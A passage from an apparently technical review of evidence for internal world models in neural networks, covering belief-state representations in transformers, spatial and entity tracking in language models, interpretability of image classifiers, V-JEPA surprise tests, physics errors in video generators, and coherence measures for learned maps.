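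Yuan and Søgaard looked for the board by testing whether different models had learned similar internal states, without relying on trained probes. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then agreed. The similarity scores ranged from about 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because two networks can agree if both keep a record of the moves, without either representing the board. Among models trained on only 20,000 games, BART and Mistral had the highest similarity score but still chose illegal moves about a third of the time, so whatever they had in common was not yet a reliable board. The replication shows that many kinds of language model can learn the game, but the best evidence that a network uses an internal board to play it still comes from the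 interventions of 2022 and 2023.

### When the inputs leave the situation uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board position, but most inputs are compatible with several situations. When they are, the ideal internal state is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation.

Suppose that one of two sources is producing a string of 0s and 1s, and that both are equally likely at the start. The first source produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. After a 1, Bayes' rule gives the new probability p′ of the first source from the old probability p:

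p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, this is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. A second 1 raises it to 0.95. After a 0, the formula uses 0.1 and 0.8 in place of 0.9 and 0.2, because these are the two sources' probabilities of producing a 0.

| Seen so far | Probability of the first source | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
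| 1, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Each step needs only the current probability and the new token, so an observer can forget the rest of the string. The rule therefore has the same form as the update rule U for the storeroom count.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers acquire such belief states. They used sources whose hidden state can change from one token to the next, for which the general rule is

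η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states and x is the new token. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for every pair of hidden states, the probability that the source produces x and moves from the first state to the second. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the updated values, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities total 1. In the example with two sources, the hidden state never changes, so T⁽¹⁾ has 0.9 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

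In one experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the letters A, B and C produced by a source with three hidden states. An observer's belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. It can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach after different strings form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers the transformer had computed after its last layer to the three probabilities, and the resulting points closely resembled the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also held up when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which string, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

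The fractal might appear even if the network stores only its next-token prediction. Ruling this out requires different beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token. A simpler source discussed by Shai and colleagues, which endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, shows how such beliefs can arise. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she sees 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. But only in the first case does she know that the token after next will be 0.

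Shai and colleagues ran their test on a source that repeatedly emits two random digits, then a third that depends on both. An ideal observer of this source has 36 possible belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many give the same next prediction. Distances between its internal states matched the distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could read the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers. A plausible reason is that the last layer has to produce the next prediction and can drop distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

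So a network trained to predict one token ahead can carry information about what happens later. These results meet the information criterion and show that the internal state is correct after each new token. They are weaker evidence that the network uses this information, because fitting a map to its activations doesn't change the activations.

Poker is a more natural case of hidden information, because players can't see each other's cards. Kamel and colleagues tried to read both the rank of a hand and a player's equity from their poker network. Equity is roughly the share of the pot that the player can expect to win given what is still unknown. The researchers hid all the other players' private cards from the network and trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict equity values calculated by simulation. The correlation between the predictions and these values was 0.59, so the probe accounted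 for about a third of the variation.

The probe's ability to estimate equity is weak evidence that the network has a belief about hidden cards. A player with two aces is likely to do well whatever the others hold, so a probe can partly estimate equity from the visible cards alone. The probe also worked best on the earliest layers, where the activations are closest to the input. A better test would change only an opponent's bets while keeping the player's own cards and the shared cards fixed. If the network's estimate fell after a confident raise, it would be inferring something about cards it could not see. The study relied on probes, so at best it meets the information criterion.

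### Places and objects in language models

Networks trained only on Othello or poker don't process ordinary language. In a well-known early study of language models, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 models' activations for the names of places and events, and could read off approximate coordinates and dates. This meets the information criterion, and Chen and colleagues' later experiment with latitude and longitude adds some evidence of use. But text contains a rough map even without a neural network. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues cite work that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the language of *The Lord of the Rings*. Cities also don't move, so a map of them can't show whether a model updates its picture when something does.

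Tehenan and colleagues studied scenes that were new to the model and described in its input. They gave a version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the model represents space, because the relation is a word in the input. The researchers therefore asked whether the model arranges the six relations like directions in space, with "left" opposite "right" and both at right angles to "above".

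In the full space of activations, the directions for "left" and "right" were about 15 degrees short of exact opposites in the later layers, but those for "in front" and "behind" were about 84 degrees short, which made them close to perpendicular. Keeping only the three dimensions along which the relations differed most brought all three pairs within about 12 degrees of being opposites. In those dimensions, adding the directions for "above" and "right" also gave nearly the direction for "above and right". Choosing the dimensions this way may have produced some of the pattern, since dimensions that separate the six relations well tend to bring out any opposites among them.

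Tehenan and colleagues then added one of these directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The model named the added direction in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain why steering worked least often for "behind".

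The intervention shows that the directions affect the model's answers. It doesn't show that they represent directions in a scene, because the model would also answer "above" if the change had only made that word more likely. The Othello experiments avoided this problem because flipping one disc changed which moves were legal on other squares, and Li and colleagues checked the model's predictions of those moves. A comparable test here would change the model's internal state to put the cup above a shelf, then ask whether the shelf is below the cup. The study therefore meets the criteria of information and, less securely, use. It doesn't test updating, because nothing in the scenes moves.

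Entity-tracking tests require a reader to keep track of where objects are as they move during a story. In 2021, researchers reported that they could read the state of objects from language models' activations. Later work traced most of this success to trivial cases, and models trained purely on text failed at a task in which objects moved between numbered boxes.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, suspected that the numbered boxes were the problem, since a person would also want pen and paper to keep track of them. They generated short stories about somebody tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The stories had five levels of complexity, with up to four objects and four locations. They tested whether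 a model gave a higher probability to a continuation in which the character takes the object from the right place than to one in which the character takes it from a wrong place. They also tested 48 people on the first four levels, giving them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

People chose the correct one of two continuations 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89.0% on the simplest stories to 76.0% on the hardest ones they saw. Among the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters (about what guessing would give) to 89.6% with 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that human-level tracking had already appeared at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words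 such as "pothlard" changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying only on familiar associations, such as keys usually being in boxes.

This is good evidence that even small language models can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that they have an internal model of the room. In all the sample stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is the destination given with the object's last move. A model could find it by looking up that one event, just as the storeroom controller with the table looked only at the last three. It would be harder to locate a key that way if Sophia put it in a box and then carried the box to the attic. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that tests of outputs can't identify the method a model uses. They didn't examine the models' activations, so we can't tell from this study whether an internal state carries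 the information or whether the model uses it.

The same reservation applies to *From Word to World*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how text-based environments, such as a simulated shop, respond to an agent's actions. The predictions were good enough to help other AI agents perform better, for example by letting them check an action before taking it. The benefit depended on the complexity of the environment and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered.

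### A network that keeps its place on a map

Beckmann and colleagues, whose test of the update formula appeared in the previous section, provide the most complete evidence for all three criteria. Their network has the same design as GPT-2, an older language model, but it learned from taxi rides instead of language. Each ride through Manhattan is written as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". The network never receives a map, and it receives its position only at the start.

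Probes and similar methods could read the current intersection from its activations. For 99.6% of the intersections, the readings were right at least 90% of the time. To test use, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They replaced the network's record of its position with an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether its next move would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. (Once is a lenient standard, and the figure doesn't give the rate of success on a typical attempt.)

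Updating was less reliable. In the earlier test, the correct next intersection ranked first for about three quarters of the streets. In a second test, linear probes predicted it correctly for 89.2% of the moves at intersections that they hadn't been trained on. Guessing among thousands of intersections would almost never succeed, but these figures still suggest that the network represents the intersections more reliably than the streets between them.

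Beckmann and colleagues found a second internal state, which represents the direction of the destination from the taxi's current position. When they set this state to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a typical deviation of 18 degrees. When they erased it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations. The network seems to have learned separately which moves are possible and which of them lead towards the destination.

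It also grouped intersections more by the moves they allowed than by how close together they were, which a person drawing a map would not do. Two intersections that allowed only north and east, for instance, tended to have similar patterns of activations. Like "mine" and "yours" in Othello, this grouping suits the task of predicting the next move.

The grouping also affects the errors the network makes. It stores the intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal state, so when the signal for one intersection is weak, the pattern for another can be stronger. If both intersections allow the same moves, the error has no immediate effect, and the network can usually use its earlier positions to recover. Otherwise it may choose a street that doesn't exist, because it has lost track of its position even though it still has a map that shows the right street. On rides much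 longer than those in training, the network made this mistake at some point in 8.5% of cases, typically after many moves and with the destination still far away. In one common type of failure, clearing the stray signals removed 80% of the probability the network had given to illegal moves.

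## World models learned from images and video

The taxi network received its starting point as a label and each move as a symbol. A network that takes camera input receives thousands or millions of brightness values, with nothing to mark where one object ends and the next begins. Some of the most detailed work on how a network gets from pixels to objects is on image classifiers, which process one still picture at a time.

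### From edges to dog heads

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that learned to sort photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and describe what they learned in *Zoom In* (2020). Each neuron in the early layers has a small grid of weights, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the picture, so a single edge detector covers the whole image.

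Most neurons in the first layer respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a contrast between two colours. They work much like the three-pixel edge detector, but on a two-dimensional patch. Neurons in the second layer add up the outputs of several edge detectors for the same angle, including pairs with light and dark reversed, so they respond to an edge whichever side is brighter. The third layer joins edges into lines and small curves, and the next two join those into larger curves, circles and object boundaries.

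In one of these steps, a five-by-five grid of weights connects each small-curve detector to a detector for larger curves, with a radius of about 60 pixels. When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the larger-curve detector activates when short pieces of curve are arranged along an arc. Small-curve detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at those positions and suppress the larger-curve detector.

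*Curve Detectors* tests whether one of these neurons, which were not explicitly trained to detect curves, responds to curves themselves or to something that merely accompanies them. Co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the neuron was. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and simple drawings of such curves raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Weaker activations came from a wider mix of images. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation, although many of the other images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The neuron still responded to curves when their colour and brightness changed, but tiny changes in a curve's angle could alter its activation dramatically.

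Rebuilding the curve detectors provides stronger evidence. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. The hand-set neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's trained neurons did.

Later layers combine parts into whole objects. One group of neurons responds to dog heads facing left and another to dog heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Other neurons respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found that the positions of the eyes, snout and fur matter, not just their presence. Similarly, a car detector needs windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Some neurons are harder to describe, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

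Boundary detectors come closer to a perceptual model than curve detectors do, because a boundary between two objects is one of the hidden causes of the picture, while a curve is only a property of it. Some of their evidence comes from neurons that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, which often happens when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. But a classifier of still images has nothing to update, and its task doesn't require it to keep a record of anything out of sight.

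### Three ways to learn from video

Videos show objects moving, colliding and disappearing behind one another. A network can learn from them without labels by predicting withheld parts of a video or what happens next, because the video itself contains the correct answer. The main approaches differ in what the network has to predict.

The most direct approach is to predict pixels. Developers hide parts of a clip, and the network fills in their brightness and colour. With x for the hidden pixels and x̂ for the network's guess, training reduces an error such as

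‖x̂ − x‖²

which adds up the squared differences. This penalises mistakes in details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a windy day. It also favours blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so that a certain pixel will be either 0 or 1. Guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average, so the network does best by predicting a faint ball on both sides. Most current video generators avoid this by learning to turn random noise into one of the many clips that would fit a prompt, instead of into their average.

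In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed that networks should predict an abstract encoding of the missing parts instead. He called this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how Meta's V-JEPA learns in this way. An encoder f turns the visible part V of a clip into lists of numbers. From these, a predictor p guesses the lists that a second encoder, f′, produces for the hidden part H. Training reduces the absolute differences between the two:

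‖p(f(V)) − f′(H)‖₁

Because the network learns its own encoding, it can leave out whatever is unpredictable, like the leaves. But it could also leave out everything, since the error would be zero if both encoders gave the same list for every clip. To help prevent this, the second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, rather than being adjusted directly by gradient descent.

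Another approach is to learn a compact simulator in which an agent can try out actions. The survey *World Models* writes what such a simulator learns as

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model can act as a simulator by estimating the probability of the next internal state, observation and reward, given the current state and the agent's action. To pick up a cup, a robot could run several sequences of movements through the simulator, add up the predicted rewards and carry out the sequence with the highest total. Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent could learn its behaviour entirely inside a simulation generated by its own model. The Dreamer systems extended this kind of learning from simple control tasks to a wide variety. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only what matters for planning, so its internal state need not contain enough information to redraw the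 board.

An agent that plans with a simulator uses the simulator's internal state by design. If a network only predicts video, researchers have to show separately that it represents objects rather than patterns of light. The approaches can overlap. For example, V-JEPA 2 applies JEPA training to robot planning, and Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive environments.

### Testing for surprise

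To test whether infants keep track of objects that are hidden from view, developmental psychologists show them a possible and an impossible event and measure, for example, how long they look at each. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the same kind of test. In one pair of clips, a ball rolls behind a screen, and in the impossible version it never comes out.

V-JEPA encodes a few frames, predicts the encoding of the frames that follow and then receives those frames. Its "surprise" at time t is simply the prediction error:

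Sₜ = ‖p(f(past frames)) − f′(future frames)‖₁

The researchers averaged V-JEPA's prediction error over each clip and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average. They didn't train V-JEPA on the task. If the missing ball raises the error, the prediction presumably included a ball that was out of sight.

V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%. The first two test sets are computer-generated, and the third consists of filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text. Since these models answer in words, the researchers asked them which of the two clips was impossible. In 10 to 15% of cases, Gemini did not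 choose a clip, and these counted as errors.

The comparison can't show that predicting an encoding caused the difference, because the models also had different training data and the researchers tested the language models differently. But V-JEPA's result doesn't depend on one particular training set or model size. A version trained on 128 hours of different videos was more than 70% accurate on every property in IntPhys, and a small version with 115 million parameters scored over 85%.

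V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, such as whether they continue to exist when hidden. On solidity (objects don't pass through each other) and collisions, its accuracy was not significantly better than that of untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be rare in the training videos, and that the model's memory of three or four seconds is too short for some tests. For each property, they chose the number of past frames that gave the best score, so the percentages are results under favourable conditions.

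Impossible events are much easier to detect when the clips are presented in pairs. In the IntPhys clips about hidden objects, average surprise was about 0.560 for possible events, and the impossible version of the same scene added only about 0.008. Surprise varied more than that among the possible clips, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Comparing two versions of the same scene removes this variation between scenes. On a larger IntPhys test set, V-JEPA made errors on 0.3% of pairs about object permanence, compared with 12.5% for people recruited online. When the clips were judged one at a time, the error rates were much closer, at 19% for V-JEPA and 24% for people, even though the researchers switched to each clip's maximum surprise, which worked better for single clips.

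### What else raises the prediction error

An impossible event may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. To separate these reasons from the effect of physical impossibility, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both scenes, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The table gives the average results for V-JEPA 2.

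| Scene | The sphere stops | The sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Gap | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the model expected unsupported objects to fall. This raises a doubt about one of V-JEPA's best results in 2025, a version's 98% score on GRASP's tests of support. If the impossible clips in those tests mostly show objects hanging in the air, a model could identify them without representing support.

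A threshold for flagging impossible events didn't work well either. Hristov and colleagues chose one using separate clips, and it flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible. When they repeated a single frame throughout other clips, the average prediction error rose, even though such a video should be trivial to predict. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor measure of physical impossibility in these models.

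The models may still contain some physical information. Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's activations to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, a newer and harder test set. The probes were right 57.9% of the time on new scenes, compared with 49.2% for the pixel-predicting VideoMAE2 and 50.0% for simple statistics of colour and motion. The advantage over pixel prediction that Garrido and colleagues reported therefore appears here too, but it is small. Probes on V-JEPA 2's activations were much better at identifying a clip's visual style, choosing correctly among four styles 97.7% of the time.

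If a model's error reflects a physical violation, it should rise where the violation happens. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the error over the whole picture with the error at the spot where the possible and impossible clips differ. They trained a V-JEPA model on recordings from cameras worn by infants and young children. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The model got 66 pairs right when judged by the whole-picture error, but in 19 of those the error at the violation itself was higher for the possible clip.

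When Xu and Cai looked only at the violation in tests of whether models expect objects to move along continuous paths, the score of an existing model trained on similar recordings fell from about 80% to 54%. But the score of a much larger V-JEPA model, trained on about two million videos, rose from about 68% to 73%, which slightly strengthened the evidence that this model has a physical expectation.

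Other recent results are also modestly positive. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions in simple simulated environments. Its prediction error rises consistently when an object jumps to a random place. Hristov and colleagues found that giving this model the wrong action with the same frames also raised the error, so its predictions depend on the action, which planning requires. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added physical measurements over time to the training of a video model, which then identified 57.8% of the impossible clips in GRASP, 2.2 percentage points more than a comparable model trained further on video alone.

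### Convincing pictures and wrong physics

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo produce clips that can look real, and some people call these generators world simulators. The surprise test is hard to apply to a generator that works from text alone. *LikePhys* (2025) explains that the test usually relies on predicting from earlier frames, which such a generator doesn't have. Researchers therefore mostly look for errors in the videos these generators produce.

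Physics is hard to measure in a generated clip because the scale of the scene and the weight of the objects are unknown. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by putting two objects in the same scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, they should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale. One generator's clip of a single sliding block looked fine, but when it generated two blocks, they reached the bottom at different times.

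For most of the laws they tested, the researchers compared two quantities that should be equal, a and b, using the score

S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

If one block takes 2 seconds and the other 3, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so even a clearly visible error can leave a fairly high score. Yet none of the six generators averaged more than 0.42 across the eight phenomena, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Wan2.2 with 14 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.419, followed by Google's Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379.

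The scores behind the average vary widely by phenomenon. Omni scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks, while no generator scored above 0.08 on collisions in which a ball pushes a block. For collisions and thrown objects, the score is the share of scenes in which the right object travels farther. Without these two phenomena, Wan2.2 would average about 0.52 and Omni about 0.51. Guessing which object travels farther should be right about half the time, so the generated collisions probably go wrong in some more basic way, for example because the blocks don't move at all.

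Larger models were not reliably better. The larger version of NVIDIA's Cosmos scored higher than the smaller one on sliding blocks and pendulums but lower on bouncing balls. *PVBench* (2026) compared six generators and found that some with the best visual quality ranked lower on physics, and that all six were weak on collisions, forces and energy changes. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined physics-focused clips from five generators and found at least one physical error in 83.3% of those shown from an outside observer's view and 93.5% of those shown from a first-person view.

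A clip counts as faulty in these percentages if it contains even one error, so the percentages can stay high while errors become rarer or smaller. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes newer generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly better than the ones researchers first tested on Physics-IQ, an earlier set of physics prompts.

A bad clip is also limited evidence about a generator's internal state, because the generator might represent the motion correctly and still fail to draw it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues cite probing studies that found some information about three-dimensional structure and motion inside image and video generators. To tell whether a generator represents the two blocks' speeds, researchers would need to read those speeds from its activations, increase one of them and check whether the block in the video speeds up. The faulty clips do show that even if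 the generator represents motion correctly, that representation doesn't reliably control the output.

### Whether multimodal language models use what they see

A multimodal language model usually receives a picture as lists of numbers that another network has computed from the pixels, alongside the tokens of the question. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture. A model asked about the colour of a banana in a photograph can answer "yellow" from what it has learned about bananas. A better test keeps the question fixed and changes the picture so that the correct answer changes.

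Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four multimodal models this way. For each physical law, they asked the same pass-or-fail question about real recordings, correct simulations and simulations that broke the law.

| Model | All phenomena | Sliding blocks | Weights on springs | Rolling cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 84% | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 84% | 52% |
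| Qwen 4B | 54% | 64% | 54% | 43% |
| Qwen 32B | 50% | 47% | 59% | 43% |

If correct and faulty clips are about equally common, a model that ignored the video would score about 50%. Qwen 32B's results are therefore close to those expected of a model that didn't use the relevant details. Gemini 3 Flash almost certainly used the video for the springs and the sliding blocks, since it couldn't have identified the faulty clips from the wording of the question. Larger models again had no clear advantage, as both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 32B did worse overall than smaller models from the same families.

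Both Gemini models did best on the springs, perhaps because this task hardly requires judging motion. The correct answer depends on how far two springs have stretched once the weights have come to rest, which a single frame can show. The cylinder task requires comparing timing across several frames. Some models receive only a sample of a video's frames (Garrido and colleagues mention systems that reduced video to one frame per second), and at that rate the decisive moment may be missing. A wrong answer is then weak evidence about whether the model can represent motion.

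The models that scored near chance in 2025 have since been replaced, and a newer multimodal model, Gemini 3 Flash, can detect at least some violations of physical laws. But detecting a violation involving a stretched spring is a different problem from detecting one involving a vanishing ball. Researchers would have to test current models on the same pairs of clips that Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on to find out whether the older failure persists.

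## Accurate prediction without a coherent model

The taxi network could mistake one intersection for another and still predict a legal move, as long as both had the same exits. The same can happen wherever very different situations allow the same next step, so a model can predict well with a poor internal picture of the world, or with none.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven keeps no record of the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs deep, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all positions.

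The missing record matters only once a column fills up, so a test of coherence has to look more than one move ahead. A theorem from the 1950s, by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, guarantees that looking far enough ahead will distinguish any two states in a system with a finite number of states and no duplicates among them. Some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one state and illegal from the other.

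### Two measures of coherence

A finite automaton is a set of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. One example is a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts at position 1 and can step left (L) or right (R), but not through the walls at either end.

| Moves so far | Position | Is L legal next? | Is R legal next? | Is "L, L" legal next? |
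|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| R, R, L | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| R, R | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A test of the next move can't tell positions 2 and 3 apart, but a test of the next two moves can.

Vafa and colleagues' measure of *compression* tests whether a network treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state. A pair of such sequences scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. For example, "R" and "R, R, L" both leave the walker at position 2, so a network that allows "L, L" after "R, R, L" but not after "R" scores 0 on that pair.

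Their measure of *distinction* checks whether a network separates sequences that lead to different states, such as "R" and "R, R". Recall is the share of continuations that really separate the two states, such as "L, L", that also separate them for the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that really separate the states. Both compression and distinction are needed because a program that allowed every move at all times would get a perfect score for compression but zero for recall.

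### Taxi rides and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way or two-way street connections. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another learned from the shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random routes.

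All three networks did extremely well by the usual standards. The next turn each rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one and let it continue. The lower half of the table shows the share of routes that were legal all the way to the destination.

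| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection correctly read by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Legal routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Detours at 1% of steps | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Detours at 10% of steps | 8% | 3% | 100% |
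| Detours at 75% of steps | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The two networks trained on shortest routes broke down almost at once, probably because a shortest route never includes a recovery from a wrong turn. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help much, since the traffic version had about ten times as many routes and did no better. The network trained on random routes performed well until most of its moves were replaced. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello-GPT, where the version trained on random games did well on both measures and the version trained on championship games did badly.

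The study's best-known result is a street map that a program drew from the random-route network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route left no alternative. The map has flyovers crossing other streets, and streets labelled north-west that run east. As a check, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors are not random.

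But a network can make systematic errors even when its internal map is accurate. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-route network can lose track of its position while its internal map still shows the right street. A program that assumes the resulting move is valid then has to draw a street that doesn't exist. The impossible map therefore describes the network's outputs, and the internal map may be much more accurate. The compression score of 0.50 also comes from a strict test, in which a single disagreement about a long continuation gives a pair of sequences a score of zero.

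Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

### Orbits without gravity

A network could have a good model of its world even if its performance on the task it was trained on shows little of it. The next study therefore examined which assumptions guide a network when it learns something new.

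In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that applies far beyond planets:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them and a constant, G. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns this law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

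Their test is easiest to follow in the corridor, which they also used, with "stay" as a third move. The researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on only 100 examples to output the label of the position where a sequence ends, and checked which labels it gave to other sequences. If the network relies on positions, any two sequences that end at position 2 should get the same label, whether that is 0 or 1. Sequences that end at different positions should get different labels about as often as those positions do in the random labelling. The researchers repeated this with 100 random labellings and scaled the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

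The top prediction of every network trained on the corridor was always a legal move. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a single internal state, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For the planets, they fine-tuned the transformer on quantities calculated from the true masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. They then trained it to output the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including these two:

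F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple program the true state of each system and ran the same search on its answers, they recovered Newton's law all five times, so the method could find it.

The search always returns its best attempt, so it would probably produce a strange formula if the network's answers followed no simple law. The strange formulas are therefore not good evidence of laws that the network follows. The main result is that the search didn't find Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were again poor. But they didn't tell these models that the numbers were forces, so the test can't show whether the models could have applied a law they had read about many times.

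### How to get Newtonian forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed for reasons designers can fix, and they made three changes.

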